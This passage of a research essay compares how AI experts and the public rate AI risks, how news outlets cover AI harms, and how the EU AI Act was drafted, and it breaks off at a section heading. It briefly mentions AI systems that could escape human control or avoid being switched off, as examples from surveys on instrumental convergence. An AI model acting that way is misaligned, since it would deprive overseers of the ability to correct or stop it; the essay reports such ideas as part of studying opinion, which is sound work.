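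| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

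The five severity scores are almost identical, so the order within the table means little. The chances of catastrophe differ more and would give a different ranking. Misalignment was outside the top five for severity, but experts put its chance of catastrophe at 9% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, 8 points lower than without them. That implies about 17% without new measures, which is close to the figure for competitive dynamics and higher than the one for false information. False information scored higher than misalignment on severity because experts were more confident that it would do at least moderate damage.

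Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide, so none of these figures is a probability of extinction. The financial threshold is much lower than the one for deaths. It comes to about $12 for each person alive, whereas a million deaths would equal a loss of $7.6 trillion at the value per life implied by the first study of Germany's nuclear exit. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have thought mainly about money because it is easy to count.

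The scale also has no level above catastrophe. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of costing $200 billion, another has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and both are otherwise negligible. The first scores (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.8 and the second (0.02 × 5) + (0.98 × 1) = 1.08. The financial risk ranks well above the extinction risk, which carries 160 million expected deaths. An expert who thought extinction was much worse could not show that on this scale. The five-year limit has a similar effect, since someone who expects the greatest danger after 2030 would give it a low score.

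The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). They did not ask the panel about the combined probability, and one disaster could count under several risks.

They also asked a simpler question, which avoids the problem with the scale. All 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years:

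- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8%
- power centralisation, 23.5%
- disinformation and influence campaigns, 22.1%
- loss of a shared sense of reality, 21.6%
- dangerous capabilities, 21.6%

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading concern got only about twice that. Misalignment was again outside the top five. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts misalignment at 18%, although the article also wrongly names fraud as the leading concern.

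Experts who study AI risk ranked bioweapons alongside disinformation, so these lists don't fit a division between journalists who care about present harms and experts who care about extinction. The five risks that still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures in place included dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. One panellist was most worried about biased systems, online misinformation and fraud, arguing that these "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". Others disagreed sharply about misalignment. Some doubted that current AI systems have goals, while one expected that by 2030 systems would complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and feared what a misaligned system could do with that ability.

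The list of risks may understate how many experts fear extinction, because it has no entry for extinction. Experts with that fear could have chosen misalignment, dangerous capabilities, weapons or competitive dynamics, which would split their votes. But someone who chose weapons and cyberattacks may have been thinking of cheaper computer viruses rather than extinction.

### Asking both groups the same questions

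The Delphi panel had no public sample to compare it with. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to 120 AI experts, 118 of whom finished the survey, and 400 registered American voters. The experts had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years. Both groups rated 18 risks, including biased algorithms, economic instability, terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation, scoring each risk's likelihood separately from the damage it would do.

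Experts and voters both considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as loss of privacy, but more damaging. Overall, voters rated risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for damage. Voters also gave existential risks in particular a higher likelihood. Misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons, was the only category that stood out as relatively more damaging in voters' ratings than in experts'.

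Experts and voters ranked the risks in broadly the same order but disagreed on the level of risk. Whether extinction ranks first for either group depends on how one weighs its low likelihood against the great damage it would do, which the survey did not specify. Voters wanted to slow AI down more than experts did, but more than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether experts were complacent or voters alarmist.

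A German survey found a similar result using very different questions. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, presented 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years. They surveyed 119 academic experts, most of whom lived in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Participants rated how likely each statement was to come true and how risky it would be for them personally. The researchers converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100, which are not probabilities.

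| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |
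| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |

On average, experts rated the statements about AI as more likely to come true and less risky than the public did. But they thought AI was far less likely to destroy humanity than the public did. They also rated some present or near-term harms as riskier than the public did, notably that AI would know everything about them and would divide society.

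Both groups gave surveillance a higher risk score than the destruction of humanity. Hardly anything could be more dangerous to a person than an event that kills everyone, so respondents probably took into account how unlikely they thought it was. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one (119 × 15 ÷ 71). Differences of a few points between experts and the public are therefore not meaningful, but the 56-point gap on the likelihood of AI destroying humanity is hard to attribute to chance.

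Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. In Brauner and colleagues' model of how positively people felt about AI, perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk among experts and about twice as much among the public. This resembles the nuclear case, in which people's support depended heavily on whether they saw any benefit.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison and covers present harms and everyday uses. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at recent AI conferences living in the United States. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts. Over the next twenty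 years, 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 56% of experts.

Pew also asked both groups about seven specific harms. The table gives the share who were extremely or very concerned about each.

| Harm | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% |
| Misuse of personal information | 71% | 60% |
| Inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
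| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The public was more concerned than the experts about five of the seven harms, by 31 points for job loss, but the two groups differed less in how they ranked the harms. Both ranked the same three highest, and the rank correlation between the groups is 0.68, compared with 0.59 between the League of Women Voters and the experts in the 1979 study. With only seven items, some of them a single point apart, this shows only that the two rankings are broadly similar. Pew didn't include extinction among the seven harms, so its survey doesn't show where either group would have ranked it.

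### How far experts disagree about extinction

Grace, who wrote the 2022 essay on slowing AI down, also led the largest surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was about 15% because a minority gave very high figures. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

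The wording mattered a good deal. Some researchers, chosen at random, received a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The higher answer suggests that the researchers did not have a settled number in mind.

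The same survey asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% of researchers saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Writers can therefore accurately cite the survey as evidence that AI researchers fear extinction, which is a claim about the level of one risk, or that they worry most about misinformation, which is a claim about how the risks rank.

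In Grace's first survey, in 2016, the median respondent also put the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5%. That figure is now routinely cited, but even the 2023 result is dated, because the researchers answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

Another much-quoted estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts and debated them over several months. About half were specialists in various risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about questions such as elections and wars. The AI specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, the figure that Saeri and colleagues cite. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the debate did little to narrow the gap.

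The tournament also shows how much risk estimates depend on the definition of catastrophe. Participants estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, with catastrophe defined as the deaths of about 800 million people. The Delphi panel gave every one of its 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe over almost the same period, even with new measures in place. The two groups contained different people and answered three years apart, but much of the difference must come from the Delphi study's far lower threshold for catastrophe.

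The tournament's results so far give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' or the specialists' estimate of extinction risk by 2100. Specialists may exaggerate a danger they have devoted their careers to, which is a reason to trust superforecasters more, but both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. A later analysis found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on such short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

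Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In 2023 Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them examine each other's arguments for eight weeks. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was about 0.1%, so an average of the two would not represent either group's view.

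A more recent survey suggests that some researchers have not followed the debate closely. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they broadly held one of two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an agent that could escape control. Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Knowing the arguments might make them worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to read about them.

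The Delphi study is newer still, but its 2025 panel did not estimate the probability of extinction. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The experts had particular trouble estimating it for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no past record to calculate a rate from.

Public estimates are at least as sensitive to how the question is asked. The tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very rare events. Comparing voters' percentages with experts' is therefore risky, because a different answer format might have changed both numbers greatly. The finding that voters consider extinction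 more likely than experts do is more reliable, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues and Brauner and colleagues each gave both groups the same answer format.

### Who answers, and where they work

Few of the experts invited to take these surveys respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers and offered $50 for a ten-minute survey, but only 118 (1.5%) completed it. Grace's 2023 survey had a response rate of about 15%. In the Delphi study, 20% of the people invited directly or nominated by other participants completed the survey, and others volunteered.

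A survey with a low response rate can overstate concern if worried people are more willing to answer. Suppose 20% of AI researchers are very worried about extinction and are twice as likely to reply as the rest. They would then make up 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or a third, of the respondents. A survey could also attract people who want to correct what they see as hysteria, so the direction of the error is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues suspect that their volunteer panellists were more concerned than experts in general. The panellists also rated only the risks they specialised in, which may have raised the scores further.

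Experts' jobs could bias their view of AI risk in either direction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may play down risks they are helping to cause, which is similar to Sjöberg's finding that specialists see less danger in the hazards they manage. But people employed to study AI risk have a professional interest in its being serious. Of the Delphi panellists who named a type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at leading AI companies, so staff at those companies had little influence on the results.

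Pew's survey provides some evidence that experts' opinions are related to where they work. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Scientists' views of nuclear power differed by employer in a similar way. In both cases, people may have chosen employers that suited their views.

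Men also made up most of the experts in these surveys, about 80% in both the Gruetzemacher and Brauner studies and 68% in the Delphi panel. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to benefit the country over the next twenty years. Some of the gap between experts and the public may therefore reflect who becomes an AI expert.

### Which side is more worried

On most measures, experts are less worried than the public about AI, as they are about nuclear power and GM food. They are less worried about AI in general, about losing jobs to it and about losing human contact. They also think it less likely that AI will escape control or destroy humanity. Voters are more willing than experts to slow AI down. All these surveys predate the extinction warnings of September 2026, which may have changed opinion in either group.

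Experts were slightly more concerned than the American public about inaccurate information, and experts in the German survey saw more risk than the public did in AI that divides society or knows everything about them. These few exceptions do not support the argument from precedent, because they are present or near-term harms, the kind that news organisations supposedly exaggerate. Experts and the public held almost the same views on regulation. In Pew's survey, 58% of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the American government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

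Experts may still give extinction a higher priority than the public does, even though they think it less likely. Someone who believes a disaster has a 5% chance of happening may want to spend more on preventing it than someone who says 20% but rarely thinks about it. Testing this would require asking both groups to choose among the same AI risks, including extinction, which none of these surveys did. The experts' lists offer only weak support for the idea, since the researchers surveyed in 2023 ranked false information first, and the 2025 Delphi panel ranked weapons and cyberattacks first.

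The clearest difference from the older disputes is that nuclear specialists told a frightened public their technology was safe, while a large share of AI researchers do not say that about theirs. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the yearly chance of its worst credible accident, with 3,300 prompt deaths, at about 1 in 10,000,000 for 100 reactors. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment in the next hundred years was 5%, or about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is about 5,000 times the reactor figure, for an event that could kill everyone. The ratio should not be taken literally, because the reactor figure came from a detailed analysis of how equipment fails and the AI figure came from researchers' guesses.

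## Which AI harms the news reports

The argument from precedent also includes the claim that the news gives existential risk too little weight. Researchers have counted how often news stories mention each kind of AI harm, and extinction is well down the list. But these counts can't show whether extinction gets too little coverage, because that depends on how much a disputed and unprecedented danger should get.

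### Harms in 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the harms in English-language online news from January 2022 to October 2024. They worked as follows:

1. They searched GDELT, a database of world news, for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition", and found about 1.2 million articles.
2. They kept only national news outlets with a usable rating for political leaning from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. This left 163,314 articles.
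3. They managed to download the text of 42,853 of these. Most of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared.
4. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each negative effect in one sentence. This produced 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles.
5. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, adding categories to an existing list as they needed them. GPT-4o then sorted all the summaries into the same categories.

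The results cover the six broad categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that the researchers had found by hand.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
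| Content safety | Child abuse images, hate speech | 8.29% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.24% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.86% |

An article can mention several harms, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The existential risk share represents about 1,180 articles. Only 38% of the downloaded articles reported any harm, so existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of all the downloaded articles. It made up 3.5% of the 47,731 harms and ranked ninth of twelve categories. The table leaves out some larger categories that GPT-4o sorted poorly, such as system failures and dangerous uses of AI in critical services, which made up 14% of the harms.

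GPT-4o's sorting was only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.60. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o did better on existential risk, where it found 95% of the cases the researchers had identified, and 75% of the cases it labelled existential were correct. If those rates held for the whole sample, the true share of articles would be about 5.7% (7.24% × 0.75 ÷ 0.95), but they come from only 38 hand-labelled examples. The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper, also mistakenly define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI. This probably had little effect, since the model still found nearly all the right cases.

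The 7% also leaves out some stories about possible catastrophes. For example, reports that a chatbot might help someone build a biological weapon counted as content safety.

Societal risks got the most coverage in every region, followed by legal risks. The share of articles covering existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. It was 6.7% in North America. These regional labels are misleading because the sample is in English. Britain and Ireland supplied 87% of the European articles that the researchers downloaded, and Israel supplied 92% of the Middle Eastern ones. France and Germany together supplied fewer than 500 articles, so the study provides little evidence about the news that most voters in the European Union read.

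Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% vs. 6.8% of articles) and environmental risk less often (0.7% vs. 2.4%). In Australia and New Zealand, 23.1% of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk, but the sample was small and the figure could represent 3 of 13 articles. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as least biased reported fewer harms in almost every category.

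Allaham and colleagues concluded that the news covered present, tangible harms more than warnings about superintelligence. They were more puzzled that it hardly mentioned environmental harm, which appeared in about a quarter as many articles as existential risk. Their sample ended before the American disputes over data centres in 2025, so that comparison may no longer hold.

### News and academic papers

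A second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared news with academic work. It used the same database, period and method for the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and found harms in 12,385 articles. The two samples overlap heavily, so the second study can't independently confirm the first.

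The main improvement was in how the researchers sorted the harms. They used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks from academia, government and industry. GPT-4o's average F1 score was 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled harms. The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each category.

| Category | All six countries | United States | Britain | India |
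| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36% | 37% | 37% | 29% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | 31% | 38% | 35% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | 20% | 19% | 15% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Privacy and security | 15% | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | 9% | 11% | 8% |

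The risks rank somewhat differently in the repository's academic papers. Misuse ranked third in the papers (71% mentioned it) and second in the news. Misinformation ranked last of the seven in the papers (46%) but roughly fifth in the news. The percentages for the papers can't be compared with those for the news, because a paper that classifies AI risks is meant to list them all, whereas a news story usually covers one or two. Allaham and colleagues observed that researchers often focus on technical failures, while news coverage focuses more on harms that people can see in society.

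This comparison is only weak evidence that the news neglects extinction, because the repository has no separate category for it. The nearest category, AI system safety, includes both AI systems that pursue their own goals and chatbots that give unreliable answers. In this category, left-wing outlets in the United States wrote mostly about unreliability, while right-wing outlets wrote mostly about mass harm or extinction. The 20% figure combines these topics, so it doesn't show which was more common.

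Other categories also hide political differences. Right-wing American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36% of their articles, and left-wing outlets in 25%. But the right-wing stories included complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that disadvantaged black and other minority applicants, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Both groups of outlets reported present harms, but their readers would probably want different laws.

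### Studies of coverage since 2024

Studies that cover news from 2025 and 2026 have mostly measured the tone of AI coverage or counted incidents, so they can't be used to update the 7% figure. Recently published studies may also rely on older news. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) came out in October 2026, but the news articles it analyzes end in September 2024.

One study used two language models to state the moral of each story about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories more often had cautionary morals about risk, greed, exploitation and bias, while stories from the other regions more often stressed progress and cooperation. About 33% of North American AI stories were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

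But about 41% of North American stories on other subjects were negative too, so North American journalists covered AI less negatively than the rest of the news. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each story was, North America's lead in the share of stories with cautionary morals fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. That adjustment may remove too much, since a story can be negative because it describes a danger of AI. The comparison with other news doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that North American journalists were not especially hostile to AI.

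Earlier coverage was often friendly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers from 2016 to 2021 and reports that 86% of the articles presented AI positively. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of 208 articles in three leading American newspapers from the year before generative AI took off, found a more cautious tone. These articles emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures, so the focus on the present predates the public argument about extinction that began in 2023.

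The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) examined 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and rated 47% of them positive. Articles about companies are unlikely to mention extinction, however. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-measurement firm CARMA, analysed 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 in 45 markets. Its list of special topics includes military AI, a backlash among young people and the influence of chief executives, but not extinction.

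Two databases compiled from news reports show more AI harms reaching the news. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that the AI Incident Database had recorded more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news has grown faster than reports of harm. None of these studies covers the increase in coverage of extinction in autumn 2026.

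### How much coverage would be enough

A critic who says the news underweights extinction needs some idea of the right weight. The table applies four possible standards. It uses extinction's 3.5% share of reported harms rather than its 7% share of articles, because shares of harms add up to 100%.

| Yardstick | Share of coverage for extinction | Verdict on 3.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | About 0.5% | Too high |
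| Expected deaths | More than 99% | Far too low |
| Experts' stated concerns | About 6% to 13% | Somewhat too low |
| Events that have happened | 0% | Too high |

The probability figure assumes that the news covers extinction and ten harms that are already happening, each with a probability of 100%, in proportion to their probability. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so extinction would get about 0.5% of the coverage (5 ÷ 1,005). Using the researchers' mean of about 15% raises this only to 1.5%. This standard always gives a present harm more coverage than an uncertain future one, however small the present harm is, because the present harm is certain.

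Allocating coverage by expected deaths reverses the result. A 5% chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths. If all other AI harms together were as bad as a million deaths, extinction would deserve 99.8% of the coverage. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would still deserve 97%. A share of 3.5% would be proportionate only if the probability of extinction were about 1 in 220,000. No newspaper allocates space this way. One that did would print little except stories about heart disease, cancer and other common causes of death, and readers would learn less from the hundredth article on each than from the first.

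Experts' concerns can substitute for these calculations. In the Delphi study, about 18% of the panel chose misalignment as one of up to three top concerns, which is 6% of all choices if everyone made three. Adding dangerous capabilities raises the share to 13%, but this is too high because many dangerous capabilities threaten harms less severe than extinction, and the news studies counted weapons in a different category. The experts also answered a year after the news samples ended.

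If news reports things that have happened, extinction itself doesn't qualify, but a well-known scientist's warning, a resignation or a parliamentary hearing about it does. Coverage of extinction should then rise and fall with what prominent people say and do about it, regardless of how great the danger is.

The argument from precedent relies on the authority of experts, so the fairest way to test it is to compare news coverage with experts' concerns. By that measure, the news gave extinction too little space up to 2024, perhaps by a factor of two to four. This shortfall is much smaller than the one implied by expected deaths. It would also disappear if a critic chose different experts, since the researchers surveyed in 2023 were most concerned about false information.

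### The complaint that extinction gets too much attention

Many critics of AI coverage have the opposite complaint. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* praises some reporters but also describes "plenty of sensationalist coverage" about killer robots and "wild claims" about existential risk. On this view, extinction stories are also hype, because reporters accept dramatic predictions about the technology without checking them. The article quotes Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, who asked whether news organisations promote AI in each boom without looking at what they wrote decades earlier. It also cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics.

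Some critics also fear that dramatic scenarios draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. If readers and regulators have limited attention, an article about extinction may replace one about a biased welfare system. Supporters of the argument from precedent also assume that attention is limited, but they think present harms are drawing it away from the risk of extinction.

With a 7% share, extinction doesn't seem to dominate the news, and Allaham and colleagues saw little sign that journalists had adopted a doomsday story. But the complaint that it dominates is partly about quality and prominence, which their method didn't measure. The method counts a front-page interview with a scientist who fears extinction and a brief item about a chatbot's mistake as one article each. The two could affect readers very differently, since agenda-setting also depends on length and placement.

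News stories can also evoke extinction when they are about something else. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. The researchers thought "hype" was too simple a word for this coverage and described it as a drama in which journalists take part.

### What extinction messages do to an audience

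Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to test whether fear of extinction displaces other concerns. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises the results, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025.

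The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were still much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the fear that extinction stories make readers stop caring about discrimination. It also casts some doubt on the argument from precedent, which implies that people rank present harms first because the news does. If a few headlines don't change the ranking, something other than news coverage may explain it. But reading headlines in an experiment is very different from years of coverage. The experiments also measured individual concern. People can become more concerned about two problems at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time.

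Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages might move people to act. They work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously but advise campaigners to talk about other subjects, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

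They cite online searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests those stories prompted the searches, but search data are a crude measure of concern, since people can worry about something without looking it up.

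In October 2025 the researchers also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs scored highest, and children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

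This method ranks messages well because respondents have to choose between them. But some theme has to come last, even if every message would persuade people to sign a petition, and the test didn't ask anyone to sign one. The test also used only three sentences about extinction, a small sample of what a campaigner could say. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the score for the whole mental health theme, and one badly written message could have done the same to the extinction theme. A high score also doesn't guarantee action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political activity, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

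Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in the test, so Americans don't reject every message about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a related counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They explain that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many people then alive remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. On this account, fear of nuclear war drew on concrete images, and fear of AI still has no equivalent.

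People can be concerned about AI and still give it low priority. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about its effect on jobs or relationships. But when they surveyed people in five countries about important problems in general, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

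A longer, more detailed argument can have a larger effect, at least on people who choose to hear it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin and took questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

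The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and 61% gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

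Many of these people were worried before they arrived, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The result is still compatible with the message test, because a short slogan about extinction may do worse than one about jobs even if an hour of argument persuades some newcomers that the risk is high. People also agree with a concern more readily than they act on it. In a 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although apparently few of them had been searching for news about it.

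## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its drafting began well before ChatGPT and ended after the public warnings about extinction, so it is a good test of whether news coverage or experts' fears shaped a major AI law. The Commission wrote the rules on present harms before AI coverage surged, and legislators added rules on extreme risks after the surge began. This history does not fit the idea that the news set the priorities, since the text should then have changed as coverage did and left out extreme risks.

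### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It sorted uses of AI by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It would allow high-risk uses, including robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and the evaluation of evidence by police, if the systems met requirements on data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Chatbots would have to identify themselves, and deepfakes would need labels. Most AI, such as spam filters, would face no new rules. The proposal was much looser than EU law on GM crops, which requires approval for each crop.

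One of the proposal's three main sources was a set of ethics guidelines published in 2019 by a group of 52 experts that the Commission had appointed. The guidelines' seven principles, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, include human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination. One of the experts, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, funds research on existential risk, but the guidelines mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote, as a long-term concern that many people considered unrealistic. Following the group's advice would have led the Commission to concentrate on present harms regardless of press coverage.

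The Commission also held a public consultation in 2020, which drew 1,215 responses. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (EU Monitor, 2021) describes the respondents as largely supportive of regulation. About 90% called breaches of fundamental rights an important concern, and 87% said the same of discrimination. But respondents were self-selected, and the questionnaire gave a fixed list of concerns that did not include extinction.

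*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces the proposal's system of *conformity assessment* to existing EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements, usually by following technical standards, before selling it. This method relies on the maker knowing what the product is for, as with a lift or a toy, so it works badly for a language model that can write poems, screen job applicants or explain a virus. The 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for such models. The choice of legal method may therefore explain the omission of extreme risks better than news coverage does.

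The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so coverage of ChatGPT can't have influenced the proposal. Earlier news stories may have influenced it. In August 2020, for example, students in England protested against an algorithm that had lowered many of their exam grades. Eight months later, the Commission included exam scoring in its list of high-risk uses, though the timing alone doesn't show that the protests were the reason.

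### How general-purpose models entered the text

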